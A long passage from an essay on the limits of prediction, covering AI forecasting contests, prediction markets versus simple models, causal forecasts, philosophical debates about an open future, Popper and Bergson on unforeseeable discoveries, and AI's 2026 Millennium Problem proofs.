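The contests have not refuted their prediction, since no AI system has yet beaten the best human teams by a clear margin. But they have not confirmed it either, because a system about to overtake humans and one about to level off would both be close to human level at some point. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then about one point by the summer, but that last change is too small to distinguish from chance.

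Even if AI forecasters stayed at the human level for a long time, that would not prove that humans had reached the limit. AI systems learn from human writing, and many see human forecasts or market prices before they answer. They could level off near human accuracy because they mostly repeat human judgments, even if humans miss much that could be predicted.

The wording also leaves room for dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they have not settled how much allowance to make for minor human faults, such as poor calibration. The phrase "simple automated tools" matters too, because human forecasters now use AI. In a study cited by Metaculus, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made 991 people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If a human team can consult the best bot before answering, the bot can hardly beat the team by much.

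In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander called the prediction a great test case. If AI stopped at the human level in forecasting, he wrote, it might also stop there in persuasion and research. If it went beyond that level, he would expect it to pass humans in those skills too. He thought there should be a decisive answer within two years.

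Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, disagreed the same month in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He expects AI to become only slightly better than humans at forecasting but "wildly superhuman at most things". He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. A superintelligence could not consistently beat a child at it, but nobody would conclude from that that superintelligence was harmless. In a footnote, he limits his prediction to the next couple of years and says an actual superintelligence might do more.

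If Reeves is right, critics of the rationalists can't generalise from a low ceiling in forecasting to a low ceiling everywhere. But a rationalist who agrees with Reeves has to explain why a mind that predicts elections hardly better than we do could still steer the world much better.

### How much markets added to simple models

Reeves bases his view partly on an earlier study, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models. The study used more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

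Their football model needs only the home team's usual advantage and each team's recent results. Home teams win 58% of games. The model adds half the difference between the shares of their last 16 games that the two teams won. If the home team won ten of its last 16 and the visitors won six, its chance is

0.58 + (0.625 − 0.375)/2 = 0.705, or about 70%.

Betting markets can also reflect injuries, tactics, weather and anything else that gamblers know. Yet their typical error in forecasting the difference between the two teams' scores was 13.3 points, only 3% smaller than the model's 13.7. For films, a model that used the numbers of cinema screens and web searches predicted opening-weekend takings to within a factor of about 2.0. The market's typical error was a factor of about 1.9, which is 6% smaller on a logarithmic scale.

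These results suggest that extra information soon stops helping. Goel and colleagues also cite reviews in which simple methods forecast business and economic data almost as well as sophisticated ones.

Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that a model which always predicts the home team's average advantage has a typical error of 14.5 points. Accounting for which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by 0.8 points, and using the market instead of the model reduced it by another 0.4. The market's improvement therefore looks small only because even basic facts about a game reduce the error so little.

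He thinks sport is a special case because leagues deliberately make it hard to predict. They use salary limits and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched, since people wouldn't pay to watch games with an obvious winner. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated the comparison using only games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. The markets' advantage was still only about 4%.

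World politics does seem more predictable than football. In the football study, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score for answering 50% every time, while the professionals on Metaculus beat the same baseline by 0.13. But some of the Metaculus questions are easy, and Alexander's example of an easy question is whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The larger figure also measures how much uncertainty humans have already removed, not how much of the rest a better forecaster could remove.

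The football study doesn't measure the limit either. It compares two methods that people had invented by 2010, and both might have missed the same patterns, as the separately trained learners did in Eaton and colleagues' example. We can show that there is room for improvement by building a better forecaster, but failing to build one only makes it more likely that there is none.

### Alexander's anchors

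Alexander tries to estimate the room for improvement by supposing that AI's final advantage over the best humans will be as large as some familiar advantage, a comparison he calls an anchor. He measures these anchors on a scale based on Metaculus scores, where professional forecasters get about 35 and a perfect forecaster gets 100. He then asks what probability the best possible AI would give, on average, to an event that a prediction market puts at 50% and that later happens.

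| AI's final advantage over the best humans is like … | AI's score | Average probability for the event |
|---|---|---|
| the advantage of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the advantage of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| the advantage of machines over humans in chess | 85 | 62% |

For the chess anchor, he starts from the handicap a chess program can give a top player and still win. This was less than one pawn when machines first beat the world champion and is now about 2.4 pawns. He rounds it up to three pawns, which he takes to be about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then gives AI three times Samotsvety's lead over the Metaculus professionals.

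An average of only 62% could still be very useful. Suppose the market probability is 50% on many questions, and a calibrated AI gives 74% on half of them and 26% on the others. It will have given a probability of 74% to about 74% of the events that happen, and 26% to the rest. Its average probability for the events that happen is therefore 0.74² + 0.26², or about 62%. This AI would pick the right side on almost three out of four of these questions.

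An AI could also get the same average by knowing the answer to 24% of the questions and agreeing with the market on the rest. It would pick the right side only 62% of the time, but its owner could act with complete confidence on the answers it knew. These two forecasters would be useful for different kinds of plan.

Alexander acknowledges that his figures are rough. He guessed some of the scores with "napkin math" that relied increasingly on AI, and a given number of points represents more progress at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Samotsvety's score could be anywhere from 40 to 50, and a ten-point difference would change the chess anchor a great deal. The higher figure comes from the team's own page about its record, which Alexander describes as something of an advertisement.

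More seriously, none of the anchors measures a limit on forecasting. The strength of chess programs depends on the rules of chess and has no known connection to how predictable a war is. The anchors do show what a modest, middling or large improvement would look like. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will continue far beyond top humans and 30% that it will level off near them. His lowest anchor, 54%, is compatible with Reeves's expectation of a slightly superhuman forecaster, so the two disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest.

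Room for improvement must also vary between questions. Alexander suggests that someone who understood AI and economics perfectly could be almost certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, whereas a football game between equal teams will always be close to a coin toss. The jobs example is debatable, since the answer may depend on laws and inventions that nobody has thought of yet. But if questions do differ this much, a single score for a forecaster's predictions about all of world politics could hide a large advantage on the few questions that matter most to a plan.

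### What would happen if?

Most of these contest questions are about what will happen, but someone making a plan needs to know what would happen if she did one thing rather than another. De Neufville observes that the probability of a single outcome is often little help to people making decisions, because they also need to know what would make the outcome more or less likely.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. The experts he interviewed in November 2026 thought that AI was still worse at conditional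 forecasts than top superforecasters and would improve gradually, but they were still preparing a test to measure this.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to practise. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score a forecast of what would follow their victory, and a prediction market has to refund the bets. A forecaster therefore gets less feedback from the same number of questions.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a Republican is president and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad this year. Voters blame the president for a bad economy, so the Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 20% if it is good. Whoever wins, the economy has an 80% chance of being in the same state next year.

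If the Democrats win, the economy was probably bad already. The chance that it will be bad next year is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the Republicans win, the same calculation gives 32%. Both forecasts are correct, and a forecaster who gave them would get the best possible expected score. But in this example the election has no effect on the economy, so a voter who chose the Republicans because 32% is lower than 68% would gain nothing.

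She needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen under each choice if everything else started out the same. Here she can get one by considering a bad economy and a good economy separately. If the economy is bad now, it has an 80% chance of being bad next year whichever party wins, and if it is good now, that chance is 20% either way.

Real cases involve many more facts than the state of the economy. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways. Asking a panel of humans for a forecast in each case would be absurd, but an AI could produce all 1,024 forecasts at a modest cost. At least one company already tries something similar, according to Alexander, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out a fact that influences both the choice and the outcome, and forecasting more combinations will not reveal the missing fact.

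Causal forecasts are difficult to check because history happens only once. After the Democrats win, nobody can observe the economy that would have followed their defeat. A company can measure the effect of an advertisement by showing it to a random half of its customers and comparing their purchases with those of the other half, but a government can't measure the effects of war this way because it can't assign wars to countries at random.

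The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it as often as they like to measure the decision's effect. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be about as large in the game as in the real world. But Freeciv has a complete set of written rules, which people who forecast wars and elections don't have.

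## If the future is open, what can a prediction be right about?

Forecasting contests grade a forecast only after the event. When the forecast is made, there may not yet be any fact for it to match. Some philosophers hold that the future is open, meaning that some statements about it are not yet true or false, or that several futures are really possible. If several futures are possible, even a mind that knew every present fact and every law of nature might be unable to say what will happen tomorrow.

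### Aristotle's sea battle

In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle imagined one person saying that an event will happen, such as a sea battle tomorrow, and another denying it. If every statement is either true or false, one of them must already be right. But if it is already true that there will be a battle, it seems that nothing the admirals do tonight can prevent it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* sets out a fuller version, which draws on the medieval logician Richard of Lavenham. In simplified form, it has four premises:

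1. Either there will be a battle tomorrow or there will be no battle tomorrow.
2. If there will be a battle tomorrow, it was already true yesterday that there would be one in two days.
3. Nobody can now change what was true yesterday.
4. If it was true yesterday that there would be a battle in two days, there must be a battle tomorrow.

It follows that if there will be a battle, nobody can now prevent it. The same reasoning applies if there will be no battle, so whichever happens is inevitable. Unlike determinism, this conclusion would hold even if the laws of nature left the battle to chance.

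Aristotle replied that there must either be a battle tomorrow or not, but that neither outcome is necessary. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer the longer argument, in which the outcome is necessary because the past is fixed. Anyone who accepts the reasoning but not the conclusion must reject a premise.

### Two branches

Suppose it is Monday and two hostile fleets lie near each other. The present state of the world and the laws of nature allow exactly two futures, one in which the fleets fight at noon on Tuesday and one in which they sail away. The chance of a battle is 70%. Philosophers draw such cases as a tree, with a single trunk for the past and a branch for each possible future. Saul Kripke suggested this idea in a 1958 letter to the logician Arthur Prior.

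The table gives each position's verdict on Monday, supposing that the fleets do go on to fight.

| Position | "There will be a battle" | "There will be no battle" | The two statements joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| Thomason | neither true nor false | neither true nor false | true |
| Todd | false | false | false |
| Ockhamists, and eternalists who believe in a single future | true | false | true |

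In the 1920s and 1930s, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave statements about an open future a third truth value, "undetermined". In his logic, the value of an "or" statement depends only on the values of its parts. Prior objected that "battle or no battle" then has the same value as "battle or battle", although "battle or no battle" seems certain and "battle or battle" should be undetermined. In 1970 Richmond Thomason avoided this by counting a statement as true if it holds on every branch and false if it fails on every branch. "Battle or no battle" holds on both branches, so it is true, although neither half of it is true yet.

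In *The Open Future* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Todd argues that both predictions are false. He assumes that the future does not yet exist and that present facts and laws leave some of it undetermined. If so, nothing on Monday could make it true that there will be a battle. He interprets "there will be a battle" and "there will be no battle" as claims about every possible future. The first is false because some possible futures have no battle, and the second is false because others do.

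Todd answers the apparent contradiction by distinguishing "there will be no battle" from "it is not the case that there will be a battle". The second is true on Monday because it requires only that at least one branch has no battle. He thinks people confuse the two for the same reason that "I don't think it's raining" usually conveys "I think it isn't raining".

Once the battle is under way on Tuesday, most people would say that anyone who predicted it on Monday was right, but Todd's view implies that the prediction was false. MacFarlane, in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, finds this "hard to swallow". He thinks that the truth of a prediction depends partly on when someone assesses it. Monday's prediction is neither true nor false when assessed that day, but it is true when assessed on Tuesday, during the battle.

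Ockhamists hold that one branch is the actual future, although the other is still possible. To them, the prediction is true on Monday even though the fleets could still sail away. They are named after William of Ockham, the fourteenth-century philosopher who tried to reconcile human freedom with God's knowledge of the future. They reject the third premise for statements that are only superficially about the past. "It rained on Sunday" is settled, but "it was true on Sunday that there would be a battle on Tuesday" depends on what happens on Tuesday. Critics ask what distinguishes the actual branch on Monday, since you couldn't find out by inspecting the ships, the admirals or the weather.

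Eternalists can say what a prediction is right about because they hold that past, present and future are equally real. If a sea battle happens on Tuesday, then on this view it exists at a later time, much as a battle in another ocean exists in another place. That battle makes Monday's prediction of it true. The prediction can be true even if nothing on Monday forces the fleets to fight, just as a historian can know how a coin landed in 1805 without believing that it had to land that way.

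The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) also describes a view on which every branch is equally real. People often associate this view with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this view, the fleets fight in one branch and sail away in the other. David Lewis objected that if both will happen, it is nonsense to wonder which will.

### What does 70% mean?

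For an Ockhamist, or an eternalist who believes in a single future, a forecast of 70% can express uncertainty about a fact, like a guess about a card that is already face down. Philosophers who think this fact does not yet exist have to explain what the forecaster is 70% confident of.

This is hardest for Todd. Someone who knows that "there will be a battle" is false should apparently give it a probability of zero, and he accepts this. The same goes for "there will be no battle". But a forecaster who gave both outcomes a probability of zero would break the rule that probabilities add up to 100% and get an infinite log loss whatever happened.

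Todd therefore separates the probability of an event from the probability of the sentence that predicts it. In *The Open Future*, a review of Todd's book, Green (2023) explains that Todd must hold that a fair coin has a 50% probability of landing heads, while the sentence "the coin will land heads" has a probability of zero. Someone placing a bet cares about the strength of the world's present tendencies, not the probability of the sentence.

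MacFarlane objects that we combine probabilities about the past and the future in ways this can't explain. In his example, a gardener decides not to turn on the sprinklers because it probably either rained yesterday or will rain tomorrow. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that it rained yesterday and a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow, and treats the two as independent. The chance that both days are dry is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so she should be 82% confident of rain on at least one of them. If "it will rain tomorrow" has a probability of zero, her confidence should be only 40%.

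In *Précis of The Open Future*, which summarizes his book and replies to critics, Todd calls this "a terrible problem" that he doesn't really know how to solve. He adds that MacFarlane has much the same problem, because it is strange to be 70% confident of a statement while knowing that it isn't true. In *Postsemantic Peirceanism*, Iacona and Iaquinto (2023) propose another way to count all such predictions as false, which they say avoids the zero probabilities.

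A forecaster need not wait for philosophers to agree about the word "will". She can attach her 70% directly to the branch with the battle and her 30% to the other, which is all that a contest asks of her. (The example supposes that somebody has already listed every branch, which is not always possible.)

### Grading without a fact in advance

Prior argued that betting would make no sense if the future were open. If someone bet on a horse and it won, the bookmaker could refuse to pay on the grounds that "this horse will win" was not true when she placed the bet. Todd adopts the usual answer, that a sensible bet specifies who pays whom depending on what happens, not on what was true beforehand.

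Scoring rules work the same way. The log score and the Brier score need only the stated probability and the outcome.

| Forecast of a battle: 70% | Log loss in bits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The fleets fight | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| The fleets sail away | 1.74 | 0.49 |
| Average, if the chance is 70% | 0.88 | 0.21 |

An organiser who agrees with Todd can calculate these numbers as easily as an Ockhamist. Even if both branches are real, each contains an organiser who sees one outcome and records one score. If the branches have weights of 70% and 30%, a forecast of 70% still gives the best weighted average score.

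An open future lowers the highest score that a forecaster could reliably earn from knowledge of the present. Suppose the laws of nature leave the battle open, with a 70% chance that it will happen. On Monday the best forecaster knows that chance, but not whether the battle will happen. Over 1,000 such Mondays, she will fall about 881 bits short of a perfect score. Someone who gives the battle a 100% chance may do better on a particular Tuesday, but not in the long run.

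Todd applies this even to God. If a lottery draw is undetermined, an omniscient being doesn't know today which ticket will win because there is no fact yet to know, so its ignorance is not a defect. An eternalist could say instead that there is already a fact about which ticket will win, but nobody can work it out from the present. On either view, reasoning from the present can't lower the loss any further.

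### Does a single battle have a chance?

All this assumes that a particular battle can have a 70% chance of happening. The mathematician Richard von Mises denied this. He defined probability as the frequency of a result in a long series of similar cases, and held that the probability of a particular person's death has no meaning. On his view, nobody can say what the chance of Tuesday's battle is without choosing a series for it. Perhaps 60% of meetings between hostile fleets have ended in battle, but 80% of those in summer and only 30% of those with a cautious admiral. Tuesday's meeting could belong to all three groups.

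In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper answered that a chance is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result. He imagined a long series of throws of a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. Sixes still make up about a quarter of the series, but each fair throw has a one-in-six chance of landing on six. Popper concluded that the chance belongs to the set-up that produces each throw, rather than to the series.

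This lets a single event have a chance, but we still have to specify the set-up. If the set-up is only that a person flips a coin by hand, the propensity for heads is about a half. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which tosses with precisely controlled starting conditions always gave the same result. If the set-up includes those conditions, the propensity is close to 0 or 1. For the battle, the set-up might include everything in the admirals' brains. Nobody could recreate that to count how often they fight, so nobody could measure the propensity directly.

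Another answer treats probabilities as degrees of belief instead of chances, as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti did in the 1920s and 1930s. A person's degrees of belief show up in the bets they would accept. A forecaster who is 70% confident of a battle would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. As MacFarlane points out, even a strict determinist, who thinks it is already settled how a coin will land, can sensibly be 50% confident of heads. This view also explains how people can be 40% confident that it rained yesterday, though yesterday's weather is no longer a matter of chance.

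Degrees of belief are personal, but some are better than others. They should be calibrated over many events, even though each event is unique. Lewis argued that when someone knows the chance of an event, her degree of belief should match it unless she has special evidence about the outcome. The two answers are therefore compatible. Forecasters should aim for the chance where there is one, and otherwise for the probability that the available information best supports. A contest can test how well they do this over hundreds of questions, but the outcome of a single battle can't establish whether 60% or 80% was the better forecast.

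### Is the physical world open?

The sea-battle debate doesn't establish that the future is open. Todd assumes that it is, and Łukasiewicz introduced his third truth value to allow for a future he already believed was undetermined. Whether the laws of nature leave anything open is a question for physics.

Quantum mechanics is the usual evidence that the future is open, but whether it supports that view depends on how the theory is interpreted. On the interpretation that was once standard, a measurement makes a system "collapse" at random into one of several possible results. On the many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse, and the equations determine all the branches into which the world splits. Bohm's version is also deterministic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it does not yet offer an alternative to the standard theories of particle physics.

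The physicist Nicolas Gisin argues that even classical physics need not be deterministic. Determinism requires the present state of the world to be exact, so a particle's position must have infinitely many decimal places. Almost all such numbers have no pattern, so writing one down would take an infinite amount of information. Gisin doubts that a finite region of space can contain that much.

In 2019 he and Flavio Del Santo proposed that physical quantities have only finitely many settled digits. Later digits have propensities to take one value or another, and become definite as time passes. When a chaotic rule kept bringing new digits of a number to the front, the forecaster had to guess the ones she hadn't measured. On Gisin's view, some of those digits did not yet exist, so no instrument could have found them. A critic can answer that infinite decimals are a harmless mathematical convenience,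 or that space may contain infinite information. No experiment has decided between the finite and infinite versions, because both give the same practical predictions.

Even when the future is open, its possible outcomes may not have chances. In 2003 the philosopher John Norton described a ball resting on top of a specially shaped, frictionless dome. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any moment and in any direction. The laws give no probabilities for these outcomes, so even a forecaster who knew them perfectly would have no correct probability to give. Some philosophers doubt that the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system. But if the real world contained anything like it, even the claim that the best forecaster knows the chances would be false in those cases.

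We may never learn from observation whether the world is deterministic or involves chance. A billiard ball on a table with a round obstacle follows exact laws, but someone who records only which quarter of the table it is in every 30 seconds will get a sequence that looks random. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued that for some processes we could not decide between a deterministic account and one that involves chance, however many observations we made. Others dispute this, because closer observation of the billiard table would reveal the pattern. Either way, a forecaster with only the coarse record has to use probabilities.

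### Which picture an open future refutes

If the laws leave some events to chance, Laplace was wrong to think that an intellect that knew the whole present would be certain of everything. More intelligence would not make those events certain in advance. This holds whether or not predictions are already true. For an eternalist, Tuesday's battle may be a fact on Monday, but a mind that knows only the state of the world on Monday and the chancy laws still cannot deduce it. If the laws are deterministic, only one future is possible, so even Todd would agree that one of the two predictions is true.

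The rationalists' definition of prediction still works if the future is open, because it requires probabilities rather than certainty. A better predictor is then one whose probabilities are closer to the actual chances.

The future can also be open to very different degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world where the laws fix everything, except that a particle appears from nowhere about once every thousand years in a vast region of space. Determinism is false there, but forecasters would hardly notice. In our world, quantum chance usually averages out in large objects, and nobody knows how much it affects an admiral's decision.

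A human forecast of 70% may therefore mix real chance with ignorance, like the 50% of the rain forecaster who had no barometer. If the chance of a battle is 95% on two Mondays in three and 20% on the third, a forecaster who could tell the two kinds of Monday apart would lose about half as much as one who always said 70%, though she still couldn't be certain about any battle.

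## Can anyone predict what has not yet been thought of?

The sea battle had two possible outcomes, and anyone could have named both on Monday. People who forecast longer stretches of history don't have a complete list of possible outcomes. Nobody in 1850 could have given a probability to a computer virus, because nobody had thought of one. If new ideas change the course of events, even a very good forecaster may leave out the possibility that matters most.

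### Popper's argument

Karl Popper made the best-known argument of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course, and his main target was Marxism. According to *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (2024), he wanted to remove the intellectual support for revolutionaries who thought they were clearing obstacles from history's path. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out the argument in three steps:

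1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Step 1 is hard to dispute after antibiotics and nuclear weapons, though it is also a modest forecast, since Popper assumes that knowledge will keep shaping events as it has so far. He supports step 2 by pointing out that anyone who could predict future knowledge would already have it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age conversation in which one person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster invents it by describing a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle.

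Popper also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Suppose a computer needs a year to find a certain proof. To predict the proof after one month, it would have to find it by then, and the proof would no longer be a future result. Popper applied this argument to a whole society of scientists and their machines.

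### What a forecaster can know about a discovery

The wheel example works because the forecaster has to say what the invention is. Many useful predictions about discoveries don't require that. If a patent office has granted about 300,000 patents a year for several years, a clerk can predict roughly how many it will grant next year without being able to write any of them. Some critics of Popper point out that people predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a television set.

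A Mises Wire article makes a more direct objection. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now, so nobody can know any of it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions, and Popper likewise hasn't proved that anyone will discover anything new. The objection is logically correct, but it barely weakens Popper's argument. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably influence history, and a forecaster who thinks this very likely has almost the same problem as one who is certain of it.

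A more damaging objection is that step 3 covers only part of history. A Marxist could know nothing about future inventions and still be right that capitalism will fall. Popper could answer that this Marxist can't rule out a discovery that saves capitalism, but that is only a reason for the Marxist to be less confident. Popper accepted in the preface that he had refuted only predictions of developments that new knowledge may influence, and he allowed predictions about what will happen under stated conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had also failed to show that laws of social development are impossible.

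Popper's point about self-prediction holds up better, but it concerns only a mind's own discoveries. A faster mind can predict a slower one's discoveries by making them first. A machine that proved a theorem today could predict that human mathematicians would eventually prove it, and roughly how. A superintelligence might therefore find human science fairly predictable, but it would know no more about the content of its own future discoveries than we know about ours.

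The date of a discovery also depends on its content. How long a proof takes to find depends on how hard it is, and mathematicians often can't tell how hard it is until they find it. Until then, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how long people have already tried.

### The cupboard of possibilities

Popper's argument doesn't rule out listing "a cure for malaria" as a future discovery and estimating when it will arrive. The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought such lists rested on a mistake. In his essay *The Possible and the Real* (1930), he recalls a journalist who asked him during the First World War what the great play of the future would be like. Bergson replied that if he knew, he would write it. He realised that the journalist imagined the play as already stored in a cupboard of possibilities, to which a philosopher might have the key.

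Before Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, the play was possible in the sense that nothing prevented it. But Bergson denied that it already existed as an idea, since anyone who had the complete idea of *Hamlet* would have been its author. Once a play exists, people project it back into the past and say it was always possible. If Bergson is right, a historian who draws the past as a tree of possibilities includes branches that nobody could have drawn at the time.

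Bergson's claim holds if it is about ideas that somebody could actually consider. A mathematician can object that the cupboard does exist, because a play of 150,000 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols is one of 30¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings, a number with more than 221,000 digits. A short program could print them all, given enough time. The list would be even less useful than Block's table of conversations, because it would include every play of that length without marking the good ones.

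The biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli make a similar claim about evolution in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021). Kauffman often cites the swim bladder, an air-filled sac that helps a fish stay at a certain depth. He thinks it evolved from the lungs of early fish after water got into them, because the mixture of air and water affected how well the fish floated. The bladder then gave worms and bacteria a new place to live. Kauffman and Roli argue that nobody who studied lungs beforehand could have listed these functions. They say the same of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. They argue that no rule generates all its uses, and that nobody can assign probabilities to the uses without a complete list of them.

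This goes too far, because every use that someone can describe in a thousand characters of English belongs to a finite, though enormous, list. Kauffman and Roli's examples support the narrower claim that nobody can pick out the important uses in advance, and how far that is true depends on who is looking. An engineer can think of more uses for a screwdriver than a toddler can, so a better mind might also foresee functions that we would miss.

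### Uncertainty without probabilities

Economists met the same problem in business decisions. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer that covers 10,000 similar houses can estimate how many will burn down next year, but a manufacturer launching a new kind of product has no comparable group of cases. Knight thought uncertainty explained profit, because if everyone could calculate the odds of success, competition would remove the reward for taking the chance.

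John Maynard Keynes gave other examples in 1937, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability for any of them.

G. L. S. Shackle, a British economist, connected this with the incomplete list. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so someone who thinks of a new possibility has to take probability away from the old ones, even if she has learned nothing about them. If she gives four outcomes 25% each and then thinks of an equally plausible fifth, each falls to 20%. Shackle proposed that people should instead judge how surprised they would be by each outcome. She could then add an unsurprising fifth outcome to four unsurprising ones without changing her earlier judgments. But she can't use degrees of surprise to average the outcomes, as she can with probabilities,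 so she can't use them to work out a fair price for insurance.

Followers of Ramsey and de Finetti reply that anyone who decides what to pay for a copper mine is betting on the price of copper, even if she doesn't call it a bet. In forecasting contests, good forecasters also do much better on one-off political questions than someone who always answers 50%, which is evidence against Keynes's pessimism about predicting wars, at least over short periods. But in those contests somebody has already listed the outcomes. Astral Codex Ten notes that superforecasters have a long record on simple multiple-choice questions and a much thinner one on "truly weird events".

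### Leaving room for something else

One way Bayesians, who treat learning as the updating of probabilities, can prepare for a possibility they haven't thought of is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". Suppose a doctor gives disease A 60%, disease B 30% and "something else" 10%. A test then produces a result that A would cause 1% of the time and B 2% of the time. To update, she also needs to know how often "something else" would cause it, and she can't work this out for a disease she hasn't imagined. The probability of "something else" rises to 29% if she guesses 5%, and to 81% if she guesses 50%. The catch-all keeps her from being certain that the disease is A or B, but her conclusion depends on her guess.

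When similar surprises keep happening, a forecaster can estimate how common they are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a rule for doing this during their wartime codebreaking. The chance that the next item belongs to a kind nobody has seen before is roughly the share of items so far that are the only ones of their kind. If a naturalist has caught 200 butterflies, and 10 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 10 in 200, or 5%. The naturalist can make this estimate without knowing what the new species looks like, but the next butterfly must come from the same population as the last 200. Nobody can guarantee that the next invention will be drawn from the same population as past ones.

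A more radical reply is to predict observations instead of named events, as Solomonoff's predictor does with bits and a language model does with tokens. Multiplying a language model's probabilities for successive tokens gives a probability for every possible play, including those nobody has written, without listing them. The predictor therefore gives every new idea a probability above zero. But people plan around events, and to find the chance of a cure for dementia, someone has to recognise which of an astronomical number of strings describe a cure and add up their probabilities. She could look for patients whose memories improve, but she wouldn't know what to look for if the event were "a disaster of a kind nobody has imagined".

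Other Bayesians have modelled what happens when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the old possibilities should keep their relative odds. If a detective suspects the butler at 60% and the cook at 40%, then thinks of the gardener and gives him 20%, the others fall to 48% and 32%, which is still three to two. The rule doesn't determine the gardener's 20%. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have also argued that the old odds should sometimes change. If the detective realises that the house might have a secret passage from the kitchen, an outsider could have used it, but she also has a new reason to suspect the cook. The model also describes how to revise beliefs after a surprise, so it is of little help to someone who had to act beforehand.

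### Five per cent

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven hard problems, the Millennium Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve another that year.

In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The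 newsletter Understanding AI reported that he had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI.

As Popper would expect, nobody could have described these proofs in the summer without already having them. But the forecasters only had to predict whether a proof would arrive, and everyone had already thought of that possibility. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago sceptical computer scientists would name AI solving Millennium Problems as a sign that it was time to panic. So the case is poor evidence for Bergson or for Kauffman and Roli, because the forecasters considered the right possibility and gave it a low probability.

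The Forecasting Research Institute had put a similar question to a panel of experts in 2025, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" beyond current AI. Those who gave high ones often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. Neither group could inspect the missing proofs to see what kind of thinking they needed, which made it hard to predict when they would be found.

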